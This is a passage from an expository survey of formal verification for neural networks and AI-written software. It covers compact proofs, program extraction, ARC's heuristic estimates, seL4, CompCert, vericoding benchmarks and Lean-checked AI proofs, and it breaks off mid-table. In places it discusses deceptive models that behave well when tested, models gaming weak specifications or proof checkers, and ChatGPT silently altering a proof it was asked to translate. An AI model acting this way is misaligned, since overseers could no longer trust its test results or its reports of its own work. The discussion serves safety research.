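The last two rows differ by one trick. Suppose y is between 0 and 10, z is between 0 and 1, and we want a lower bound for y + (z − y). If we take the worst case of each part separately, we get 0 + (−10) = −10, although the true minimum is 0. This treats y as if it were two separate quantities, as interval bound propagation did with ReLU(x) in 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). We can avoid this by first moving the part that depends only on y out of the bracket, so that it cancels. But you have to know which quantities vary a lot and which hardly vary, which you learn by studying the network.

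### Small errors that might add up

Some of the shortest proofs guarantee almost no accuracy, as little as 0.0003%. This is because trained weights combine a simple pattern with small irregularities that nobody can explain, which Gross and colleagues call noise.

Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 errors, each either +0.001 or −0.001. If the signs are random, the size of the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof that uses no information about the signs has to cover the case where they are all the same, which makes the size of the total 10. In these networks, the weights for attention come from multiplying several tables of numbers. Gross and colleagues could replace the final product with a simple pattern with little error. But when they simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger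 than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

They could avoid this by multiplying the tables out, but that makes the proof longer. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network don't build up. If so, the problem is likely to be worse in networks with many layers.

Their general arguments are about exact arithmetic, but their calculations use floating point, a gap we also saw with ACAS Xu. They leave it to future work.

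### Proofs as a test of explanations

An explanation of a network can sound convincing and be wrong. Researchers have repeatedly disagreed about how networks work when trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face (8 + 7 = 3 on a 12-hour clock), and on related tasks such as combining two reorderings of a list. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how one team proposed a single algorithm for all such tasks, and another team then found a different mechanism in networks trained under identical conditions.

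Proofs let us compare explanations of a network, because a better explanation should lead to a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Gross and colleagues found that the closer a network's attention was to the simple pattern, the higher the accuracy they could guarantee with a proof of the same length. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned a new explanation and an earlier one into proofs, and the new one gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) did something similar for a layer of ReLUs that earlier work on modular addition had left unexplained.

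Work from 2026 covers larger image networks, but with different guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour, and uses verifiers like those in VNN-COMP to prove that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout a region of inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proves only that its method would find the same circuit after limited changes to its set of examples. This makes the explanation more dependable, but the network could still behave badly.

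Whether compact proofs can work for large models is an open question. Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is understanding the model. That seems right for the parts of a model that have an explanation, but the noise may not have one.

### Extracting a program from a network

If a network is too messy to prove things about, we can try to copy its algorithm into a program simple enough to verify. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, describes this plan in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network learns a task, another AI system works out what the network learned and writes it as ordinary code, and a verifier proves that the code meets a specification.

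Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the middle step for simple tasks. (Tegmark is one of the team.) They used recurrent networks, which read a list one entry at a time and keep a few numbers, called the hidden state, as their memory. Their system, MIPS, works as follows:

1. Train networks of different sizes on the task and keep the smallest that gets every test example right.
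2. Simplify the weights without changing what the network computes, then round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the hidden states that occur. If they fall into tight clusters, label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Make a table of how the label changes with each input, and search for the shortest formula that fits the table.
5. Put the formulas into a Python loop.

For the addition of two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four clusters. Four clusters make two bits, which turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS produced a program that comes to this:

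```
carry = 0
for i from 0 to 9:
    digit[i] = carry xor s[i] xor t[i]
    carry    = 1 if carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1, else 0
```

The numbers s and t start with their least significant digit, and xor gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the addition method taught in school, done in binary.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model current at the time, solved 30 of the 62 from examples but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. MIPS failed on the other tasks mainly for two reasons. Sometimes noise blurred the clusters and put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information in continuously varying quantities, so there were no clusters to find.

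Some extracted programs are harder to read than the adder. The one that keeps a running total starts with 884, subtracts each number, and then outputs 884 minus the result. It's correct, but the 884 is only an artifact of how the network stored its total.

### What has been proved about the extracted programs

"Solved" means the program got every test example right. Michaud and colleagues proved only one of the 32 programs correct, the adder. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and added the specification and the intermediate claims the verifier needed.

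The Dafny specification requires both inputs to have exactly ten bits and drops the last carry, so 1,023 + 1 gives 0. The proof therefore doesn't cover all numbers, although Tegmark tells his audience that it does and the paper makes a similar claim. A computer could have tried all 2²⁰ (about a million) pairs of ten-bit numbers in moments.

A general proof isn't hard, though. In each pass through the loop, carry + s[i] + t[i] equals the new digit plus twice the new carry. By induction, the digits so far, together with the carry in the next place, always equal the sum of the parts of s and t read so far, for numbers of any length. We can prove this because MIPS produced a short program with a recognisable carry. Proving it from the network's weights would be much harder.

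Nobody has proved that the network agrees with the program. MIPS uses only the hidden states that occur in its examples, and rounding the weights could change what the network computes. This doesn't matter if we discard the network and run the program, because the proof about the program doesn't depend on the network, which we used only to find the program. But if we keep running the network, we have no proof about it.

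We could try to prove that a network like the adder follows the program extracted from it. We would draw a box around each cluster of hidden states, then use interval bound propagation to show that every state in a box moves into the correct box for each possible input. If that succeeds, induction proves that the network follows the program on inputs of every length. The proof may fail if the boxes have to grow with each step.

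Later researchers have extracted programs from other kinds of network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovers short programs from small transformers trained on formal problems, using a language whose operations resemble a transformer's. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two AI models each wrote a Python translation of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested, but nobody proved that they would do so in every position. The network was also probably much easier to read than a trained one, because an AI model had written its weights directly, following an explicit plan.

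The plan also needs a specification, which we have for addition but not for recognising cats. The plan is most promising for tasks that we can specify exactly but don't know a good algorithm for. For most of what large language models do, we have neither a specification nor any evidence that a short program exists.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that giving up worst-case guarantees may be the way to overcome the noise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, published a proposal for doing so in 2022. The proposal is to estimate how a network behaves by reasoning about its weights, without requiring the reasoning to be a proof.

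*Formalizing the presumption of independence* calls such reasoning a heuristic argument. We assume that quantities are unrelated unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Suppose two neurons are each active on half of all inputs. With no other information, we estimate that both are active at once on a quarter of inputs. If we then learn that the second neuron's input is always minus the first's, as in the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), we lower the estimate to zero. A valid proof never needs revising like this, but a heuristic argument lets us estimate the total of the 10,000 small errors at around 0.1 by presuming that their signs are unrelated.

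ARC also wants to avoid relying on samples. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, compares sampling with heuristic arguments using the numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 have this property. In sampling, we assume that the other numbers are like those we checked, so we estimate 52%. In a heuristic argument, we can start from 50% and presume that the numbers are unrelated. The 20 extra cases then don't change our estimate for the unchecked numbers, so the overall estimate stays within a few millionths of a percentage point of 50%.

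This matters for safety because sampling can miss rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. A deceptive model might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. An estimate from the weights could in principle detect catastrophic behaviour without an example of it.

The main success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output, over random inputs, of ordinary layered networks with random weights. The method carries statistics such as averages and variances from layer to layer, much as interval bound propagation carries ranges. For networks with many neurons per layer, it is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, both in theory and in experiments.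 The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes this as an early step.

The method is accurate on average over random weights, but the weights of trained networks are far from random, and an estimate that ignores the structure training creates could be badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center plans to give the estimator a description of this structure as extra advice. By its own account, it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of doing so.

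### The conjecture that there are no coincidences

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan assumes that whenever a network does something remarkable, there is a reason that somebody could write down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics, that an outrageous coincidence always has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

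A reversible circuit transforms a string of bits in small steps, each of which can be undone. A circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about 1,000 matches, and the chance of none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

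Some circuits nevertheless have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind. More exactly, some verifier V, which runs in polynomial time, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, there is an advice string of polynomial length that makes V accept the circuit.
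- For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice works like a proof, except that V may accept some circuits that lack the property. If V could never make this mistake, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. NP = coNP would mean, for example, that every logical formula that can't be true has a short proof that it can't. Allowing V some mistakes leaves room for the advice to be a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

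ARC replaced an earlier version of the property, which was about circuits that output 1 on every input, because a verifier could handle most of those by trying a few random inputs, without any advice. With P, a random search needs about 2ⁿ attempts to find a match, which is infeasible when n is 100.

The conjecture claims that a verifier exists and that, for every remarkable circuit, some advice exists. Even if it is true, we might not be able to find the verifier or the advice. The Alignment Research Center also thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably unprovable in ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The center still hopes to find a particular verifier that probably works.

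### Tests and objections

There is little evidence for the conjecture. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those that had the property also had a very obvious structure that explained it. Small circuits may not be representative of larger ones, because they have little room for anything complicated.

One objection is that coincidences happen. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, replies that the principle allows for this. There are about 1,000 statements that take 10 bits to write down, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. Only a much less likely event, relative to the length of its description, needs an explanation. He adds that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if property P turned out not to be rare among random circuits.

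Sceptical notes called *refuting NCP* suggest that the principle holds for uninteresting reasons in many systems that are easy to compress, but does not hold in general. If trained networks are among those systems, ARC might not need the general claim. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) restates the conjecture for neural networks, which are closer to what ARC cares about, but takes no position on whether it is true.

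Cryptography raises a more practical difficulty. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can scramble a program so that nobody can learn anything useful from its text beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an explanation might exist but be infeasible to find. The Alignment Research Center accepts this, and proposes watching the network throughout training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. That would require access to the whole training process, and nobody has yet shown how to do it.

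ARC also intends to train models until their estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is small enough. Training could lower the estimate without lowering the risk, so it puts pressure on the estimator, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's search did on its checker. A sound verifier would withstand that pressure, because whatever it certifies is true. We would need some other reason to trust a heuristic estimator on networks that training has selected for low estimates. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to check the estimates by reading the explanations, since it isn't looking for explanations that humans can understand.

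## Software built together with its proof, by people and by AI

In most of the cases so far, someone looked for a proof about a finished program or a trained network. Programmers can also plan the code and its proof together, and avoid designs that would be hard to prove correct. The best-known large example is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls a computer's memory and processor and decides what every other program may do, so a fault in it can undo the security of everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, which means it does only the most basic of these jobs and leaves the rest to other programs.

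### Four descriptions of one kernel

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor), according to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it. The group verified 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for every verified line of code. People wrote it by hand in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Coq. The project took about 25 person-years. About twelve of these went into verifying the kernel, and most of the rest went into tools and proof libraries.

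The team described the kernel at four levels of detail:

1. The abstract specification describes what the kernel does in response to each request.
2. The design adds data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a prototype in the language Haskell and translated it automatically into Isabelle.
3. The C code does the same work in a form that runs fast.
4. The binary is the machine code that a compiler produces from the C.

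A proof shows that each level refines the one above, which means the lower level never does anything the upper level doesn't allow. For example, the specification might allow the kernel to run any program that is ready, while the design always picks the one with the highest priority.

To prove refinement, we match up the states of the two levels, such as a list in the design and the memory that stores it in C. We then show that if two states match and the lower level takes a step, the upper level allows a step after which they match again. By induction, they match after any number of steps, so the proof holds however long the kernel runs.

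Together, the three proofs show that the binary does only what the specification allows. The team could then prove security properties of the specification and infer that the binary has them too. One of these properties is integrity, which means that no program can change data without authorisation.

Proving confidentiality takes more care, because a valid refinement of a specification can still leak secrets. If the specification lets the kernel fill an unused field with any number, a design that fills it with part of another program's password is a valid refinement. The proof therefore needs a specification that doesn't leave such choices open.

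Writing the code and the proof together also meant changing both. A diagram in *3 Years After L4 Verified* (2012), from the team's research organisation, NICTA, shows the process as a loop. The team revised the design or the code whenever a proof exposed a bug or the kernel was too slow, and any new feature started the loop again.

### What seL4 users still have to trust

The trusted base of a verified system is everything that has not been proved correct but must be correct for the result to hold for the running system. The team's 2010 paper *seL4* listed the compiler, assembly code, hardware and the boot code that starts the kernel. The later proof about the binary removed the compiler from the list for the versions of seL4 it covers. Users also have to trust the core of Isabelle, which checks each step of the proof.

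The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. Over that time, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the parts that rely on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, as well as defects in versions the proof doesn't cover, such as the multiprocessor version. This is the project's own account, but it is what we would expect if the proof is sound and the remaining risk lies in the trusted base.

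The project still tests the verified code, mainly to check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted, which no refinement proof can show.

### Random testing of a verified compiler

CompCert, another verified program, is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues built in Coq, with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source requires. In 2011 a separate group, Xuejun Yang and colleagues, published the results of a harder test, which used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

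"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports hundreds of bugs found with Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated C programs. The tests found no bugs in the verified middle end of the CompCert compiler, the part that rearranges code to make it faster, but they found middle-end bugs in every other compiler tested. The latest version of CompCert at the time was also the only compiler tested that Csmith never caught translating a program incorrectly, after about six years of processor time.

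Csmith found bugs in the parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. Earlier versions produced wrong code because of mistakes in the front end, the part that reads the C text, which Leroy had not yet verified. In another case, CompCert produced an impossible instruction for PowerPC processors. The instruction has 16 bits for a distance in memory, so the distance can't go below −32,768, but CompCert tried to use −44,432. The proof's description of the processor left out this limit. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary, caught the mistake.

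As with the binary search bug that Bloch reported, the theorem was true of the machine described in the proof, but the real machine was slightly different. Random testing can find such differences because it runs on the real machine.

### Checking each result instead of the program

Verifying a compiler takes years, and each change to the compiler requires redoing part of the work. An alternative is to leave the compiler unverified and check its output each time it runs. Three methods do this.

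George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for computers that run programs from strangers:

1. The receiver announces a safety policy, such as "never read memory outside your own area".
2. The supplier sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver's computer works out, from the program's text, a formula that is true only if the program obeys. It then checks that the attached proof proves this formula.
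4. If the check succeeds, the program runs.

The supplier has to find the proof, which may be difficult. The receiver doesn't need to trust the supplier. If somebody alters the program on the way, the formula usually changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still works, the altered program is safe too, though it may no longer be useful.

Translation validation applies the same idea to compilers. After an ordinary compiler has run, a separate tool tries to prove that the machine code from that run matches its source. For example, the seL4 team compiled the kernel with GCC, a widely used compiler that nobody has verified, and then proved that the resulting binary matched the C code. This proof doesn't rule out GCC compiling other programs wrongly.

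A certifying algorithm supplies a certificate with every answer that a simple checker can use to confirm it. For example, a graph is bipartite if we can colour its points red and blue so that every edge joins a red point to a blue one. K₃,₃ is bipartite because we can colour one group of three points red and the other blue. The Petersen graph isn't bipartite because it contains a pentagon.

A program can decide this by colouring one point red, its neighbours blue, their neighbours red, and so on, starting again for each separate piece of the graph. If every edge ends up with two colours, the program returns the colouring. If some edge joins two points of the same colour, the program traces the path from each of them back to where the paths meet. The two paths are both odd or both even in length, so together with the edge they form a cycle with an odd number of edges, and the program returns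 that cycle. The checker comes to this:

```
check(graph, answer, certificate):
    if answer is "bipartite":
        accept if every point is red or blue
        and every edge joins a red point to a blue one
    if answer is "not bipartite":
        accept if the certificate lists an odd number of points,
        each joined to the next, and the last to the first
```

If the checker accepts a colouring, the graph is bipartite by definition. If it accepts an odd cycle, no colouring exists, because the colours would have to alternate around the cycle, and after an odd number of steps the starting point would need the other colour.

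This proof doesn't depend on the program that produced the certificate, so every answer the checker accepts is right even if that program is full of bugs. The proof doesn't show that the program will always supply a certificate that passes. When the program fails to supply one, the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher took up the idea after a program in their library of algorithms wrongly reported that a planar graph was non-planar. A certifying version of the program returns either a planar drawing of the graph or a subdivision of K₅ or K₃,₃ contained in it.

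*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a general division of labour in which a prover with exponential time produces a certificate and a verifier limited to polynomial time checks it. Levin's universal search depends on the same difference between finding a solution and checking it.

### Models that prove their own answers

A trained network can take the place of the program that produces certificates. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define what it means for a network to do this well. They start with a fixed verifier V, which a person has written and proved to have two properties:

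- Completeness: some prover exists that can convince V of the right answer to every question.
- Soundness: if an answer is wrong, no prover can make V accept it with a probability above a small number s, whatever the question.

V may ask the prover several questions before deciding, and may choose them at random. A model is β-self-proving if V accepts its answers with probability at least β when the inputs are drawn from a given distribution. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − s.

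Soundness holds for every question and every model, including a model trained to deceive V, whereas β is only an average for one model. Completeness guarantees that a perfect prover exists, but not that training will find it.

Accepting a small chance of error can make checking much faster. Hutter's example of a problem that is hard to check was multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, A and B. To check a claim that the product is C, V can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 6n² operations. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C contains a nonzero number. Changing the corresponding entry of r from 0 to 1 changes that row's result, so at most one of the two choices hides the mistake. A wrong table therefore passes one check with probability at most one half, and 20 independent checks with probability at most one in a million.

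Amit and colleagues tested their definition on a simpler task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the certificate is the pair 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. V checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left side, which equals 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6. Here s is 0, because V never accepts a wrong answer.

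They trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, in four ways:

| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewarding proofs that V accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second network gave many right answers that it couldn't prove. The intermediate steps, which come from Euclid's method for finding common divisors, closed most of the gap between right answers and proved ones. The networks also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than the training examples showed.

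The first network is right slightly more often than the last, but its user can't tell which answers are wrong. With the last network, the user knows which 96% are right and can work out the remaining 4% by other means. Euclid's method, a short program with a known proof, makes that easy for this task, so the experiment only demonstrates the idea.

The approach needs an exactly specified task and a verifier made for that task. Amit and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, though they suggest that one model could learn to satisfy several verifiers. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that the verifiers in such work are made by hand, and considers trained verifiers. A proof of soundness for a handmade verifier doesn't carry over to a trained one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a human verifier, who can make mistakes during the check, whereas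 the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every step exactly.

### Language models that write code and proof together

When the task is to write a program, the certificate can be a proof that the program meets its specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can write both the program and its proof. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from an informal description.

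They used three systems. Dafny, introduced earlier with the extracted adder, and Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust, leave many routine proof steps to automatic solvers. Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, requires the author to write out more of the proof.

One task is to add two binary numbers of any length, with the least significant digit first. In simplified notation, the specification is:

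```
value []       = 0
value (x :: v) = x + 2 · value v

If v and w contain only zeros and ones, then so does add v w, and
value (add v w) = value v + value w
```

The model has to write `add` and prove the last two lines. Unlike the proof about the extracted adder, a solution here covers numbers of every length. The test runs as a loop:

1. The model receives the specification, with gaps for the code and the proof.
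2. It fills in the gaps.
3. A script looks for cheating. For instance, the word `sorry` makes Lean accept a statement without a proof, and a model could also try to replace the specification with one that is always true.
4. Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the result.
5. If anything fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually up to five attempts in all.

Bursuc and colleagues tried nine models:

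| System | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Tasks involving arithmetic on long binary numbers were among the hardest. At least one model solved 48% of them in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus. Bursuc and colleagues think Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it uses the machine's actual number types, so a proof has to rule out overflows like the one in binary search. They attribute the low scores in Lean to the models' training, which concentrated on mathematics instead of code.

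Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, far fewer than seL4, but the models are now more than a year old and the field moves quickly. On a related test, where models add missing proof steps to existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding benchmark alongside a newer one, Dalek Bench, in which a model completes or repairs Lean proofs inside an existing project.

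Bursuc and colleagues also examined a sample of the successful solutions by hand. In about 9% the specification was too weak, as a sorting specification would be if it didn't require the output to be a permutation of the input. In another 15% the specification had been mistranslated from one language to another. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the task was meant to require. The models did find trivial solutions when weak specifications allowed them, and the proofs of those solutions were valid.

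### A verified program with two bugs

By 2026 language models were writing much larger verified programs. clawdbytes' *When AI writes the software who verifies it* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean. Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance and no special training for proofs. The new version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data and decompressing the result gives back the original.

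This theorem is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the compressor saves any space. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. The theorem also applies only to files that the compressor produced. An attacker can construct a file in some other way, and the theorem doesn't cover what happens when the program tries to decompress it.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of strange inputs. According to the extract on the blog jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the code that Claude had written in Lean. They did reveal two bugs that the proofs didn't cover.

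One bug allowed a denial-of-service attack, in which an input makes a program unusable. No theorem ruled this out because the specification did not cover it. The other bug was a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. It was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so a bug there can affect programs whose own code is correct. As with CompCert, the testing supported what had been proved and found bugs only outside it.

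The trusted base also depends on how people connect the proof to the running program. Slides from Lean (2026) give two examples. Amazon uses SampCert, a program that generates random noise to protect privacy, with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. A tool extracts the running code from the Lean version, so users have to trust this tool instead of Lean's compiler. Microsoft is verifying its cryptographic library SymCrypt, which engineers write in Rust and a tool called Aeneas translates into Lean for the proofs. If Aeneas made a mistake, the theorem could be about a slightly different program from the one that runs.

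The checker can be wrong too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, 65 times the length of the seL4 proof. Nobody can read that much, so confidence in the proof depends on Lean. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) then showed a very short fake proof of the same theorem that appeared in Lean as successfully checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers fixed it in the next one. The discovery doesn't show that any real proof is wrong. But a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its work might find such a bug by accident, so important proofs are worth running through a second, independently written checker.

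### 722 manuscripts from one model

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean.

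Nobody has proved anything about the model, but the results with Lean proofs don't require it, because Lean checks a proof without any information about who or what wrote it. Each proof covers only one theorem, so the model's next answer is still just a claim until it has its own checked proof.

The rest of the collection had no certificates, and the day after the release OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

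Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Those failures don't affect a theorem that Lean has checked, but readers of the other manuscripts need to know how often the model is wrong before they can decide how far to trust it.

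OpenAI had been more careful two months earlier, when it announced solutions to ten older problems. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs that never used `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

### A proof of the theorem, but not of the paper

A Lean proof can also certify less than readers assume. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It published a paper in ordinary mathematical English together with a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they don't match. (Hansen also worked on the theorem about networks that no training algorithm can compute.)

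They illustrate the problem with the exercise of proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT silently corrected the factorisation to (x − 1)²(x + 1) and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted it, so the theorem is true, but the proof they had asked about is still wrong.

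One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof is different. In another place, both the bound and the argument for it differ from the paper's.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have to review the paper as they would any other, because the Lean proof certifies only the final theorem. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, but anyone who wants to use one of its lemmas elsewhere can't rely on the Lean proof to certify that lemma. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

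They also argue that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that always works, but a person can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as they did. The comparison is much shorter for the final theorem, because a reader has to check only its statement and the definitions it depends on. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

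## Proposals for guarantees about general-purpose AI

If Lean has checked a proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Some researchers want to extend this to everything a powerful AI system does, including its actions in the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed in *Provably safe systems* that machines should carry out an AI system's instructions only if the instructions come with a proof that the action is safe. They argue that an AI system can't prove something false, however intelligent it is, and that a reliable checker can confirm its proofs with little computation.

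One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Under the proposal, the design software would produce only designs with a proof that they are safe for humans. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would also need proofs of safety to work, and the chips that run AI systems would accept only certified programs.

The programs would be proof-carrying code. Tamper-resistant chips, which Tegmark and Omohundro call provable contracts, would check a formal rule before letting a device act. Higher-level contracts would control changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote. People would write the specifications with help from AI. AI systems could write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker.

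Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of these programs won't be neural networks, which they consider "far too messy" to verify easily. AI systems could extract the programs from networks instead, as in Tegmark's plan described earlier. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this needn't make the programs slower, because the advantage of neural networks is in learning an algorithm, not in running it afterwards.

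They also claim that this is the only path to controllable AI. Their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they infer that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI system may find a way to do so.

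This is right for a finite machine in a fully described finite environment, because a search through all the states would either find a violation or amount to a proof. (The true but unprovable statements discussed earlier were about infinitely many inputs.) But the search may be infeasible, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that there is a flaw. Outside the machine, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms leave something out. If they don't include the strength of a lock, nobody can prove that the lock will hold, even though it may.

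### Guaranteed Safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro later joined fifteen other researchers to describe a broader family of approaches. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, say that a guarantee needs three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
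- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

The evidence can be a proof that the system always meets the specification or a proved limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow estimates of this limit that become exact as the amount of computation grows.

A specification such as "nobody gets hurt" needs a world model because whether it holds depends on how the surroundings respond. The model can allow for many possible behaviours instead of predicting one. For example, it could include every path a pedestrian could take at up to 3 metres per second, and the vehicle would have to be safe for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling people because it may be impossible to build an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour.

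We can also allow for mistakes in the world model. Suppose we prove that a robot is safe for n steps if the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε. Then the robot is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the robot takes ten steps a second, the guaranteed probability of safety after a day is only about 42%. The true probability may be much higher, since not every mistake in the model leads to an accident. But the proof assumes a value for ε, which has to be justified separately.

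### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
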